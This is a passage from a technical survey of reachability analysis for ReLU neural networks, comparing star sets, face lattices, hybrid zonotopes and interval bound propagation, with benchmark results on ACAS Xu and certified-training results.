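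No algorithm can avoid this growth, because just writing down the result takes exponentially many steps. The problem is much smaller for networks with few inputs. The input box of an ACAS Xu network has ten inequalities and 32 vertices, and an affine map into a layer of 50 neurons can't increase the number of vertices.

### Star sets

A star set is a polytope stored as an affine map together with a list of inequalities. It consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α. The set contains all points

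x = c + α1v1 + … + αmvm with Cα ≤ d.

Any polytope Ax ≤ b is a star whose centre is the origin, whose basis vectors are the unit vectors along the axes, and whose constraints are Aα ≤ b. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used stars to compute exact reachable sets. The four operations work as follows:

- **Affine map:** the program replaces c by Wc + θ and each vi by Wvi. The constraints stay the same.
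- **Cut:** inserting the formula for x into h·x ≤ g gives (h·v1)α1 + … + (h·vm)αm ≤ g − h·c. The program adds this one inequality to the constraints.
- **Emptiness:** the star is empty exactly when no α satisfies the constraints, which one linear program can check.
- **Range:** each coordinate of x is a linear function of α, so two linear programs give its minimum and maximum.

To apply a ReLU to coordinate i, the program splits the star at xi = 0 into two stars with the same centre and basis vectors, each with one extra constraint. In the star where xi ≤ 0, it then sets entry i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero.

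The upper arm of the small network's V shows the whole procedure.

1. The input square has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1.
2. The first affine map moves the centre to (−1, −1) and the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1).
3. The first neuron can be positive or negative. On its positive side, the program adds the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 1.
4. The second neuron receives α1 − α2 − 1. A linear program finds that its maximum under the constraints is 0, at α = (1, 0), so the neuron is off. Setting the second entries to zero gives the centre (−1, 0) and the basis vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0).
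5. The output layer moves the centre to (−1, −1) and both basis vectors to (1, 1).

The result is

y = (−1, −1) + α1(1, 1) + α2(1, 1), with −1 ≤ α1, α2 ≤ 1 and α1 + α2 ≥ 1.

Since α1 + α2 ranges from 1 to 2, these points form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The star uses two coefficients for this one-dimensional set because the program never eliminated a variable. The half-space description 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1, y2 = y1 is shorter, but reaching it would have required elimination. The linear programs for emptiness and range don't need this projection.

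The coefficients also keep their meaning from one layer to the next, so α1 and α2 here are still the inputs x1 and x2. If the specification forbade y1 > 0.5, the cut would add α1 + α2 > 1.5, leaving a triangle in the input square that contains exactly the inputs that cause a violation on this arm. Tran and colleagues found the violating inputs of an ACAS Xu network in the same way, using a specification they wrote for the purpose. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 reached the forbidden region, and constructing all the violating inputs from them took about a second.

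Each star gains at most one constraint per neuron and no new coefficients. A star in an ACAS Xu network always has five coefficients, even in a hidden layer with 50 coordinates. Each neuron can still split a star in two, so N neurons can produce 2^N stars. The linear programs that compute the neurons' ranges also grow as constraints accumulate through the layers.

### Face lattices and incidence matrices

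Vertex form would avoid most of these linear programs if it also recorded which vertices share an edge. A face lattice stores this information by listing all the faces of a polytope and which faces contain which others. A face is the part of the polytope that touches a plane with the whole polytope on one side. Vertices are faces of dimension 0, edges have dimension 1, and the largest flat sides, called facets, have one dimension less than the polytope. A tetrahedron, for example, has four vertices, six edges and four triangular facets.

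To cut a polytope, the program evaluates the cutting plane's equation at each vertex. If all the values have the same sign, the plane misses the polytope. Otherwise, each edge whose ends have opposite signs produces a new vertex, each two-dimensional face that the plane crosses produces a new edge, and so on for higher-dimensional faces. The new faces contain one another in the same way as the old faces that produced them, so the program can write down both halves without solving anything.

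Yang and colleagues keep the lattice in the input space and store the affine map next to it, much as a star does. For each neuron, they write the switching condition in terms of the inputs. In the small network, the first condition is x1 + x2 = 1. At the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the square, x1 + x2 − 1 equals 1, −1, −1 and −3. The two edges that meet at (1, 1) cross the line at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the program separates the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the rest of the square. For the second neuron, x1 − x2 − 1 equals −1, 0 and −2 at these corners. It is never positive on the triangle, so the neuron is off there, which the star method needed a linear program to determine.

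The weakness is that the number of faces can grow exponentially with dimension. A cube in n dimensions has 3^n faces, counting the cube itself, because on each face every coordinate is fixed at −1, fixed at 1, or free. That is 243 faces for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure becomes complicated in high dimensions.

A facet-vertex incidence matrix is more compact. It has one row per facet and one column per vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex and a 0 elsewhere. A three-dimensional cube has a 6 × 8 matrix with four ones in each row. The matrix also determines the edges, since two vertices share an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets that contain both. Moving the vertices by an invertible affine map leaves the matrix unchanged. The matrix still needs a column for every vertex, so it doesn't help with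 boxes that have hundreds of dimensions.

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, use such matrices to find all inputs that give unsafe outputs and retrain the network on examples of those inputs. Their program follows one polytope through the network at a time and discards it early if a rough enclosure shows that its outputs are safe. This was five times as fast as a fully exact analysis and used half the memory.

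### Hybrid zonotopes

All the formats above describe convex sets, so an exact method needs a separate object for each piece of the output. A hybrid zonotope can represent the whole non-convex union as one object. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each scaled by a multiplier that can take any value between −1 and 1. A constrained zonotope also requires the multipliers to satisfy linear equations. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some multipliers are binary, meaning they can only be −1 or 1. Each combination of binary values gives one constrained zonotope, so nb binary multipliers describe a union of up to 2^nb convex pieces, some of which may be empty.

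The small network's V needs only one binary multiplier β. It consists of the points

y = (1, 0) + ξ1(½, ½) + ξ2(½, −½)

for which ξ1 + ξ3 = β − 1 and ξ2 + ξ4 = −β − 1, with ξ1 to ξ4 between −1 and 1. If β = 1, the second equation forces ξ2 to be −1, while ξ1 can take any value. The points then run from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If β = −1, the first equation forces ξ1 to be −1, and the points run from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The multipliers ξ3 and ξ4 don't move y. They only turn inequalities into equations, as the definition requires.

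A program builds a larger but more systematic version. It writes the graph of a single ReLU, two line segments, as a hybrid zonotope with four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations. A third equation connects the neuron to the previous layer. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network with N neurons therefore needs 4N continuous generators, N binary ones and 3N equations. *zonoLAB* (2023), which describes a MATLAB toolbox for these sets, also counts the generators of the input set. With these included, the small network has ten continuous generators, two binary ones and six equations, and the four combinations of the binary multipliers correspond to its four activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network would have 1,205 continuous generators, 300 binary ones and 900 equations.

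The size of the description depends on how the set is constructed. An earlier algorithm by Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, splits the set at every neuron and then takes the union of the two halves. Each half carries its own copy of the description, so the number of binary generators can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adding one ReLU graph per neuron instead keeps the growth linear.

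The many cases still matter when a program checks whether a hybrid zonotope is empty, because it must decide whether any combination of binary values satisfies the equations. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021), which introduced the format for systems that combine continuous motion with logical switches, reports that constructing new sets takes little time, though every operation except linear maps enlarges the description. Analyzing the resulting set is harder, since testing for emptiness is NP-complete and finding a range is NP-hard. A solver can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, so it rarely has to try them all.

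How many it can rule out depends partly on how the program writes the set. Solvers get their bounds by letting the binary multipliers take any value between −1 and 1. Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, call a description sharp if this relaxation gives the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. The formula for the V above is sharp, because letting β take any value between −1 and 1 gives exactly the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Other descriptions of the same set can give a larger relaxation, and the paper shows how to convert them into sharp ones.

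### The costs side by side

The table uses LP for a linear program and MILP for a mixed-integer linear program.

| Format | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Emptiness | Range of a coordinate | What can grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space form | Substitution if the matrix has an inverse, otherwise elimination | Add one inequality | 1 LP | 2 LPs | Inequalities during elimination |
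| Vertex form | Move each vertex | Find the edges, then the crossing points | Check for vertices | Compare vertices | Vertices, with the dimension |
| Star set | Multiply the centre and basis vectors | Add one inequality | 1 LP | 2 LPs | Number of stars |
| Face lattice | Move each vertex or update the stored map | Check signs at the vertices, then split the lattice | Check for vertices | Compare vertices | Faces, with the dimension, and number of lattices |
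| Incidence matrix | Move each vertex or update the stored map | Check signs at the vertices, then update the matrix | Check for vertices | Compare vertices | Vertices, with the dimension, and number of matrices |
| Hybrid zonotope | Multiply the centre and generators | Add one generator and one equation | 1 MILP | 2 MILPs | Cases inside the MILP |

The number of pieces can also grow exponentially for half-space and vertex form if the program uses them to compute an exact reachable set.

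### Exact stars and face lattices on ACAS Xu

The 2019 paper on stars compared them with Reluplex and with the polyhedron program that splits on one neuron at a time, on 17 ACAS Xu problems where the property always holds. The star and polyhedron programs both used 90 processor cores, so the difference between them mainly reflects the storage format. The polyhedron program solved ten of the problems within its one-hour limit, and on those ten the star program was about 50 times as fast on average. The paper's figure of more than 70 times also counts each timeout as a one-hour run.

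Stars were also about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but Reluplex didn't use parallel computing. On one network, Reluplex took 653 seconds to check property 3. The star program was slower on one core, at 790 seconds, but took only 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 on 90.

A year later, Yang and colleagues tested face lattices on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, with a limit of five hours per problem. The star and lattice programs ran on eight processors and Reluplex on one. The table gives the total time where a method settled all 45 networks.

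| Property | Reluplex | Exact stars | Face lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 of 45 settled | 14 of 45 settled | 31,312 s |
| 2 | 43 of 45 settled | 14 of 45 settled | 255 s |
| 3 | 28,454 s | 7,457 s | 511 s |
| 4 | 11,880 s | 1,157 s | 296 s |

One of Reluplex's answers for property 2 was wrong, because the output of its supposed counterexample satisfied the property. The 255-second figure for face lattices apparently leaves out the time for computing the reachable sets, which the program could reuse from property 1 because both properties have the same input set.

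For properties 3 and 4, much of the face lattices' lead over stars came from the star program's implementation. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe a newer version that first estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the coefficients, so it solves fewer linear programs. On the same processor model, with four cores instead of eight, it took 1,371 seconds for property 3 and 470 for property 4. Face lattices were about 2.7 and 1.6 times as fast as this version, down from 15 and 4 times with the earlier one. The older polyhedron program timed out on most of the networks, so Tran and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

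Face lattices did best on deep networks with very few inputs. On a test network with three inputs and 1,427 neurons, both exact methods found 25,312 output pieces, but lattices took 449 seconds and stars took 1,824. On another with three inputs and 3,057 neurons, the lattice method found 462,833 pieces in about five and a half hours, while the star method timed out after ten hours.

A method that doesn't compute the exact set can still be much faster. ReluVal, which repeatedly splits the input box and bounds the outputs with interval arithmetic, settled property 1 on all 45 networks in 467 seconds, while the lattice method took 31,312 seconds.

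Verification tools still use stars, usually together with methods that need less computation. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the tool nnenum combined stars with zonotopes and linear bounds and took part in ten benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses the tool NNV but describes NNV's exact star method as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional systems.

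### Hybrid zonotopes in 2025 and 2026

Hybrid zonotopes have so far been practical mainly for small networks, or for larger ones after some simplification. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that they scale only to small networks because the mixed-integer programs are hard to solve. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the exact representation during training.

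Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, simplify the network before computing its reachable set. They remove a neuron if its range, multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, is below a threshold, and add an interval to the next layer that covers the neuron's possible contribution. They also replace the two-piece graph of some ReLUs with a triangle that contains it, which removes one binary multiplier per ReLU. The resulting set is an over-approximation, or exact if both simplifications are switched off.

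One experiment compared hybrid zonotopes with α-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, on two networks that recognise handwritten digits. It used 1,000 images in which the brightest pixels could take any value in a dark range. With the smallest disturbance, both methods proved the same share of images robust on each network, about 86 percent. With the largest, hybrid zonotopes proved 68.8 percent robust on the bigger network and α-CROWN 66.7 percent. Hybrid zonotopes took 3.6 seconds on average, more than five times as long as α-CROWN's 0.66 seconds.

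A network for small colour photographs had 62,464 neurons in its hidden layers. The simplification left 3,295 of them for the smaller of two disturbances and 3,812 for the larger, and the computation took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper describes this as a 90 percent reduction in each layer, but with the larger disturbance the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 neurons. The paper doesn't report what share of images was proved robust for this network, so the short time doesn't show whether the simplified set was precise enough to be useful.

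In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact sets for networks that feed their output back as the next input. Only unstable neurons need a binary multiplier, so the method first finds a range for each neuron. Exact ranges would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so it uses faster linear bounds instead. The final set is still exact, because loose bounds only make the method encode more of a ReLU's graph than it needs, and the equations exclude the unused part.

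The example has two carts with springs and dampers, and two networks with 12 neurons in total represent the carts and their controller. The cumulative number of unstable ReLUs grows from three at the second step to nine at the fifth, so the exact set at the fifth step has nine binary multipliers from the network and at most 512 convex pieces. If the user limits the number of binary multipliers, the program keeps the exact graph for the unstable neurons whose triangles have the largest areas and uses the triangle for the rest. With a limit of two, the resulting sets contained the exact ones but were visibly larger.

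*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) makes a similar compromise without computing reachable sets. It describes a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for every unstable neuron as too slow and a purely linear relaxation as too inaccurate. It instead solves many small problems that each treat only a few neurons exactly.

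## Interval boxes: how they are propagated and where they lose precision

Exact methods slow down because unstable neurons multiply the number of cases to consider. Interval arithmetic avoids this by keeping a single box per layer, without splitting on neurons or solving linear programs, but the box it returns can be much larger than the reachable set.

### The propagation rule

Suppose the values entering a layer lie in a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u. The box has centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2, where r is a vector with one entry per coordinate. The smallest box around its image under the affine map z ↦ Wz + b has

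- centre Wc + b
- radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values appear because each coordinate can move in whichever direction raises the result, up for a positive weight and down for a negative one. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program simply applies it to both bounds.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) call this procedure interval bound propagation (IBP) in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Each layer takes two matrix products, one for the centre and one for the radius, so bounding a network takes about as much work as running it twice. Computing the lower and upper bounds directly would take four products per layer.

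The input square of the small network has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first layer gives both values before the ReLUs centre −1 and radius 2, so they lie between −3 and 1. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, which is a box with centre (½, ½) and radius (½, ½). The output layer moves the centre to (1, 0) and enlarges the radius to (1, 1). The resulting bounds, 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1, are too loose to prove the limit y1 ≤ 1.5.

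### Where the extra points come from

The smallest box around the V-shaped exact reachable set is 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1. This box contains unreachable points such as (0, 1), but it would be tight enough to prove the limit. IBP computes a box twice as large.

The other half comes from boxing the hidden layer. The ranges of h1 and h2 are exact, since each neuron reaches 0 and 1. However, the network only produces pairs (h1, h2) in which at least one value is zero, and a box cannot represent this constraint. The box also contains (1, 1), so adding the two maxima in the output layer gives 2. The range of y2 = h1 − h2 is still exact, because its extremes occur at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the network produces.

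If the input set is a box, the first layer's ranges are exact because the inputs vary independently. The values passed to later layers all depend on those same inputs, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so the ranges it computes can be too wide. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

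The result can therefore depend on how a formula is written, as *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) illustrates with a squared sum. On the square −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, interval arithmetic bounds (x1 + x2)² between 0 and 4. If it bounds the terms of x1² + 2x1x2 + x2² separately, the lower bound drops to −2.

Depth makes this worse, because each layer can widen the box again. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) bounds the width of the output box by the width of the input box times the norms of all the weight matrices. For ReLU networks this holds if the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights. In the small network both norms are 2 and the input width is 2, so the bound is 8, while the actual width is 2. Seven layers with norm 2 would multiply the bound by 128. For a fixed network, the formula gives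 a tighter bound only for smaller input boxes.

If the property is linear, a program can avoid the loss from boxing the outputs. Gowal and colleagues combine the property with the last affine layer and bound the result over the hidden box. Suppose the small network must satisfy y2 ≤ y1. Even the smallest output box is not enough to prove this, because it contains (0, 1). But y2 − y1 = −2h2, and h2 is never negative, so the hidden box is enough to prove the property. The same step doesn't help with y1 ≤ 1.5, because h1 + h2 still reaches 2 on the hidden box.

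### Splitting the input box

A program can cut the input set into smaller boxes, propagate each one and take the union of the results. The table shows two ways of halving the input square.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
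| x1 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting at x2 = 0 makes one neuron stable in each half. The two output boxes together form the smallest box around the V, which proves y1 ≤ 1.5. Cutting at x1 = 0 leaves both neurons unstable in the right half, so the overall range stays the same, but the left half needs no further cuts because its output is always (0, 0).

With smaller cells, the union also approaches the shape of the V. If the input is divided into 64 cells of side ¼, then in each cell one hidden neuron is always zero and the other varies by at most ½. The output boxes are therefore squares of side at most ½ that lie along the two arms.

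When each input's range is split uniformly, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten intervals per input give 100 cells for two inputs and 100,000 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A 28 × 28 image would need 10^784 cells, or about 10^236 if each pixel's range were only halved. Uniform splitting is therefore practical only for networks with few inputs.

### Maximum sensitivity

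Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, combine splitting with ordinary runs of the network. They cover the input set with equal cubes, run the network at the centre of each cube, and bound how far the output can move within the cube. The maximum sensitivity is the largest such distance in the infinity norm. For each cube, the program works as follows:

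1. It starts with the centre x and the radius δ of the cube.
2. For a neuron with weights w and bias θ, the value before the activation function lies within δ(|w1| + … + |wn|) of w·x + θ.
3. The program applies the activation function to both ends of this range and takes the larger change from the neuron's value at the centre.
4. The largest change in the layer becomes the radius δ for the next layer.

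The final radius defines a cube around each simulated output, and the union of these cubes contains the reachable set. The method works for any activation function that never decreases, including ReLU and tanh.

If a single cube covers the whole input square of the small network, its centre is (0, 0), where both hidden neurons are 0. Each can rise by at most 1, so the radius after the hidden layer is 1. The output layer doubles it, giving −2 ≤ y1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ y2 ≤ 2. This box has four times the area of the IBP box. It is larger because one radius has to cover all the neurons of a layer in both directions, even though the hidden values can't be negative. The true maximum sensitivity is 1, since all coordinates of points on the V lie between −1 and 1. The paper presents the layer-by-layer result as the maximum sensitivity itself, but it is only an upper bound, which is still enough for soundness.

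The first experiment used a network with two inputs, five tanh neurons, two outputs and random weights. Both inputs ranged from 0 to 1.

| Radius of each cube | Runs of the network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

Halving the radius quadruples the number of runs because there are two inputs. For n inputs and the box ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the paper gives the general count as ⌈1/(2δ)⌉^n. This formula is correct for a box of side 1, as in the experiment, but the box ‖x‖ ≤ 1 has side 2 and needs ⌈1/δ⌉^n cubes.

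Finer cells can also settle a property that coarser ones leave open. On a different input set for the same network, the method could not verify a safety limit with 15 cells but did so with 60. Another test used a network that predicts the position of the end of a two-joint robotic arm from its joint angles. The researchers trained it on angles from 75 to 105 degrees but wanted a guarantee from 60 to 120 degrees. In 5,000 random runs, every predicted position was within the allowed region. The method was inconclusive with a cell radius of 0.05 radians but proved safety with 0.02. All these networks had only two inputs and five hidden neurons, so the tests show little about larger ones.

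### Using sample runs to decide where to split

Uniform splitting refines every part of the input set, even where a rough bound would do. The program from Xiang and colleagues' 2020 paper, available as IGNNV, avoids this by first running the network on many sample inputs and drawing a box around the outputs. Any correct estimate of the output range must contain this sample box, so a cell whose output box lies inside it can't enlarge the estimate and doesn't need splitting. The program bisects every other cell until each piece either has an output box inside the sample box or is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

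On the small network, evaluating the four corners of the square gives (1, 1), (1, −1), and (0, 0) twice, so the sample box is 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 1. The output box of the whole square doesn't fit inside the sample box, so the program bisects the square. If it cuts at x2 = 0, the output boxes of both halves fit and it stops with two cells. If it cuts at x1 = 0, the left half's box fits but the right half needs another cut, so it stops with three cells. In both cases the program finds the exact ranges of y1 and y2. Because it stops there, it never approaches the shape of the V, whereas uniform splitting does.

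The paper reports a repeat of the robotic arm test with a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 sample runs. Guided splitting needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, while uniform splitting needed 16,384 cells and 4.43 seconds. Both methods gave the same output range.

The program in the printed listing takes a cell off its work list before checking its width, and stops at the first cell that is too small to split. It doesn't add this cell's output box to the result, so the returned set could miss reachable outputs. An implementer should fix this.

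The paper also applies the method to a cruise control system. A network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons each sets a car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds while the car in front brakes. At each step, the program bounds the network's output, and a second tool, CORA, computes the positions and speeds the cars can have at the next step. These determine the network's next input box. The computed sets show that the car keeps a safe distance for the five seconds after the braking starts. In such a loop, an overly wide box at one step widens the input set of the next, so precision matters more than in a single run of the network.

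*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) had already divided the input set into cells for this kind of loop. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also splits adaptively, and can use any verifier that returns interval bounds on the network.

### The same function can have tight or loose boxes

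How loose a box is depends on the network's weights and structure as well as on the function the network computes. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns the exact range, 0 to 1, for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

The small network can be repaired in a similar way. Replace the output y1 = h1 + h2 by

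y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2).

This caps y1 at 1, which changes no output on the input square because y1 never exceeds 1 there. Interval propagation, however, now bounds the value inside the new ReLU between −1 and 1, and both the ReLU's output and y1 between 0 and 1. One extra neuron removes the whole error, but choosing the cap required knowing the true maximum in advance.

Baader and colleagues use the same cap to prove a general theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives the range of f on every box of inputs, with an error of at most δ at each end. When the boxes are single points, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

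The proof cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. A cap keeps each network's interval between 0 and 1, so one slice can add at most δ/2 to the error. For a given input box, almost every slice is clearly full or empty, and its interval is a single number. At most two slices cause an error at each end of the range, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

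The theorem suggests that interval methods have no fundamental limit. Baader and colleagues take it to mean that if training fails to find an accurate network with tight boxes, either the network was too small or the training algorithm missed the right weights. But the required network may be enormous. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to most common activation functions and point out that the networks constructed in both proofs grow exponentially with the size of the input domain.

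They also prove that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A single interval computation over all inputs of such a network would give the approximate range of f. If f is itself given as a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1, finding its range to within any tolerance below ½ is harder than the NP-complete problems. So there is no efficient way to convert a robust network into one whose boxes prove that robustness.

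### A limit with three data points

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that holds for networks of any size. Their example has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled −1 and 0 labelled +1. The sign of the network's output is its predicted label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier correctly labels every input less than 1 away from any of them.

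The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does this by computing 1 − |x|. On the interval from −a to a around the middle point, both ReLUs range from 0 to a. Interval arithmetic subtracts both maxima and gets the lower bound 1 − 2a. It can therefore prove the label only for a below ½, although the network is robust for every a below 1.

Other networks do better, but interval bounds can't verify any network at every distance below 1. A perfectly robust network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some box strictly between them includes that output. So for some a and b with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, the computed range over [a, b] contains 0. The true outputs on [a, b] are all positive, but the interval bounds can't prove it.

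Networks with one hidden layer have a stronger limit. If points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, no such network can classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them and have interval arithmetic prove every label up to the distance α. That is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. The network's graph has to zigzag, and each turn needs neurons whose slopes offset those of earlier neurons. Slopes with opposite signs cancel in the function, but their absolute values add up in the interval's radius, so the intervals at one end become too wide. For any such set of points, the paper also constructs a network with one hidden layer that is perfectly robust, so the difficulty lies in proving robustness with intervals.

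The paper presents these results as an explanation for why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones, but for deep networks the theorem does not prove this. The universal approximation result implies that, for any fixed distance below 1, there is a network whose classification of the three points can be proved with interval arithmetic. The theorem rules out only a single network that works for all distances up to the midpoint. Tests on images use a fixed distance, so the size of the required network and the difficulty of finding it may explain more of the accuracy gap.

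*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that enclosures more precise than interval boxes make more functions of one variable exactly analysable. But even the tightest enclosures that treat each neuron separately cannot exactly analyse some simple convex functions of several variables.

### Training networks to have tight boxes

IBP is fast enough to run at every training step, so developers can train a network to have tight boxes instead of bounding an ordinary network afterwards. Training on deliberately disturbed images makes a network harder to fool but gives no guarantee. In one example by Gowal and colleagues, a strong attack with ten restarts failed to change the label of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search then found a disturbance of the allowed size that made the network classify it as a two.

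Gowal and colleagues propagate a box around each training image and form the worst case allowed by the output box. The correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest. The training loss, which measures how badly the network classifies, is

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

Using the full box from the beginning makes training unstable. The method therefore starts with κ = 1 and a box of size zero, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and enlarges the box.

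The propagation rule explains why such training produces networks that are easy to bound. The radii appear in the loss, so training adjusts the weights to reduce them. It can make weights smaller, or it can keep a neuron off over the whole box, which sets that neuron's radius to zero. It can also avoid cancellation between paths. In the small network, x2 reaches y1 with weight +1 through h1 and weight −1 through h2. When both neurons are on, x2 has no effect on y1, yet both paths add to y1's radius. If all paths from an input to an output have the same sign, interval propagation through two successive affine maps gives exact output ranges. These changes also restrict the functions a network can compute, which helps explain why accuracy falls.

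The table shows the share of test images for which Gowal and colleagues could not prove that the network gives the correct label, alongside the best previous result for a single network. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The disturbance is the largest allowed change to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Disturbance | Previous best | Trained with IBP |
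|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

They computed these shares with a mixed-integer solver rather than with boxes, and counted an image as unproven if the solver ran out of time and a simpler relaxation also failed. Their largest experiment used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They proved that the network labels about 6 percent of the images correctly at a disturbance of 1/255. Random guessing would label 0.1 percent correctly.

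These results were surprising because several earlier methods used tighter bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that training with boxes consistently outperforms training with more precise bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods for training provably robust networks.

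### The cost in accuracy

Baader and colleagues report that the 2018 CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 49.49 percent of undisturbed images and was proven robust on 32.04 percent. Ordinary networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy on undisturbed images.

Newer methods try to reduce this loss by making the training bound less strict. SABR propagates only a small box around the most harmful disturbance an attack can find. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image. The SABR box doesn't cover all allowed disturbances, so its bounds don't prove robustness to all of them, and a complete verifier has to check the trained network.

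Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that networks trained for provable robustness still generally perform far worse on undisturbed images than ordinary networks. They also question how researchers have measured progress, because each method can be set to trade ordinary accuracy for proven accuracy, and most papers report only one setting. A new method can then look better because its developers chose a different trade-off or tuned it more carefully. A 2025 benchmark, CTBench, tuned the methods more systematically and obtained stronger guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it often favoured proven accuracy and markedly reduced ordinary accuracy on some tests.

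In their own comparison, they searched for each method's best compromises, the settings where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can rise without lowering the other. Many of these settings beat the published ones on both measures, so earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly. Recent progress was much smaller than reported, especially for larger disturbances. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

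## Zonotopes, triangle relaxations and linear bounds

Interval propagation ignores how the neurons of a layer depend on one another. Other enclosures lose less precision because they keep linear relations between the inputs and the neurons. They still describe each layer with one convex set, so the number of cases doesn't grow.

### The triangle relaxation

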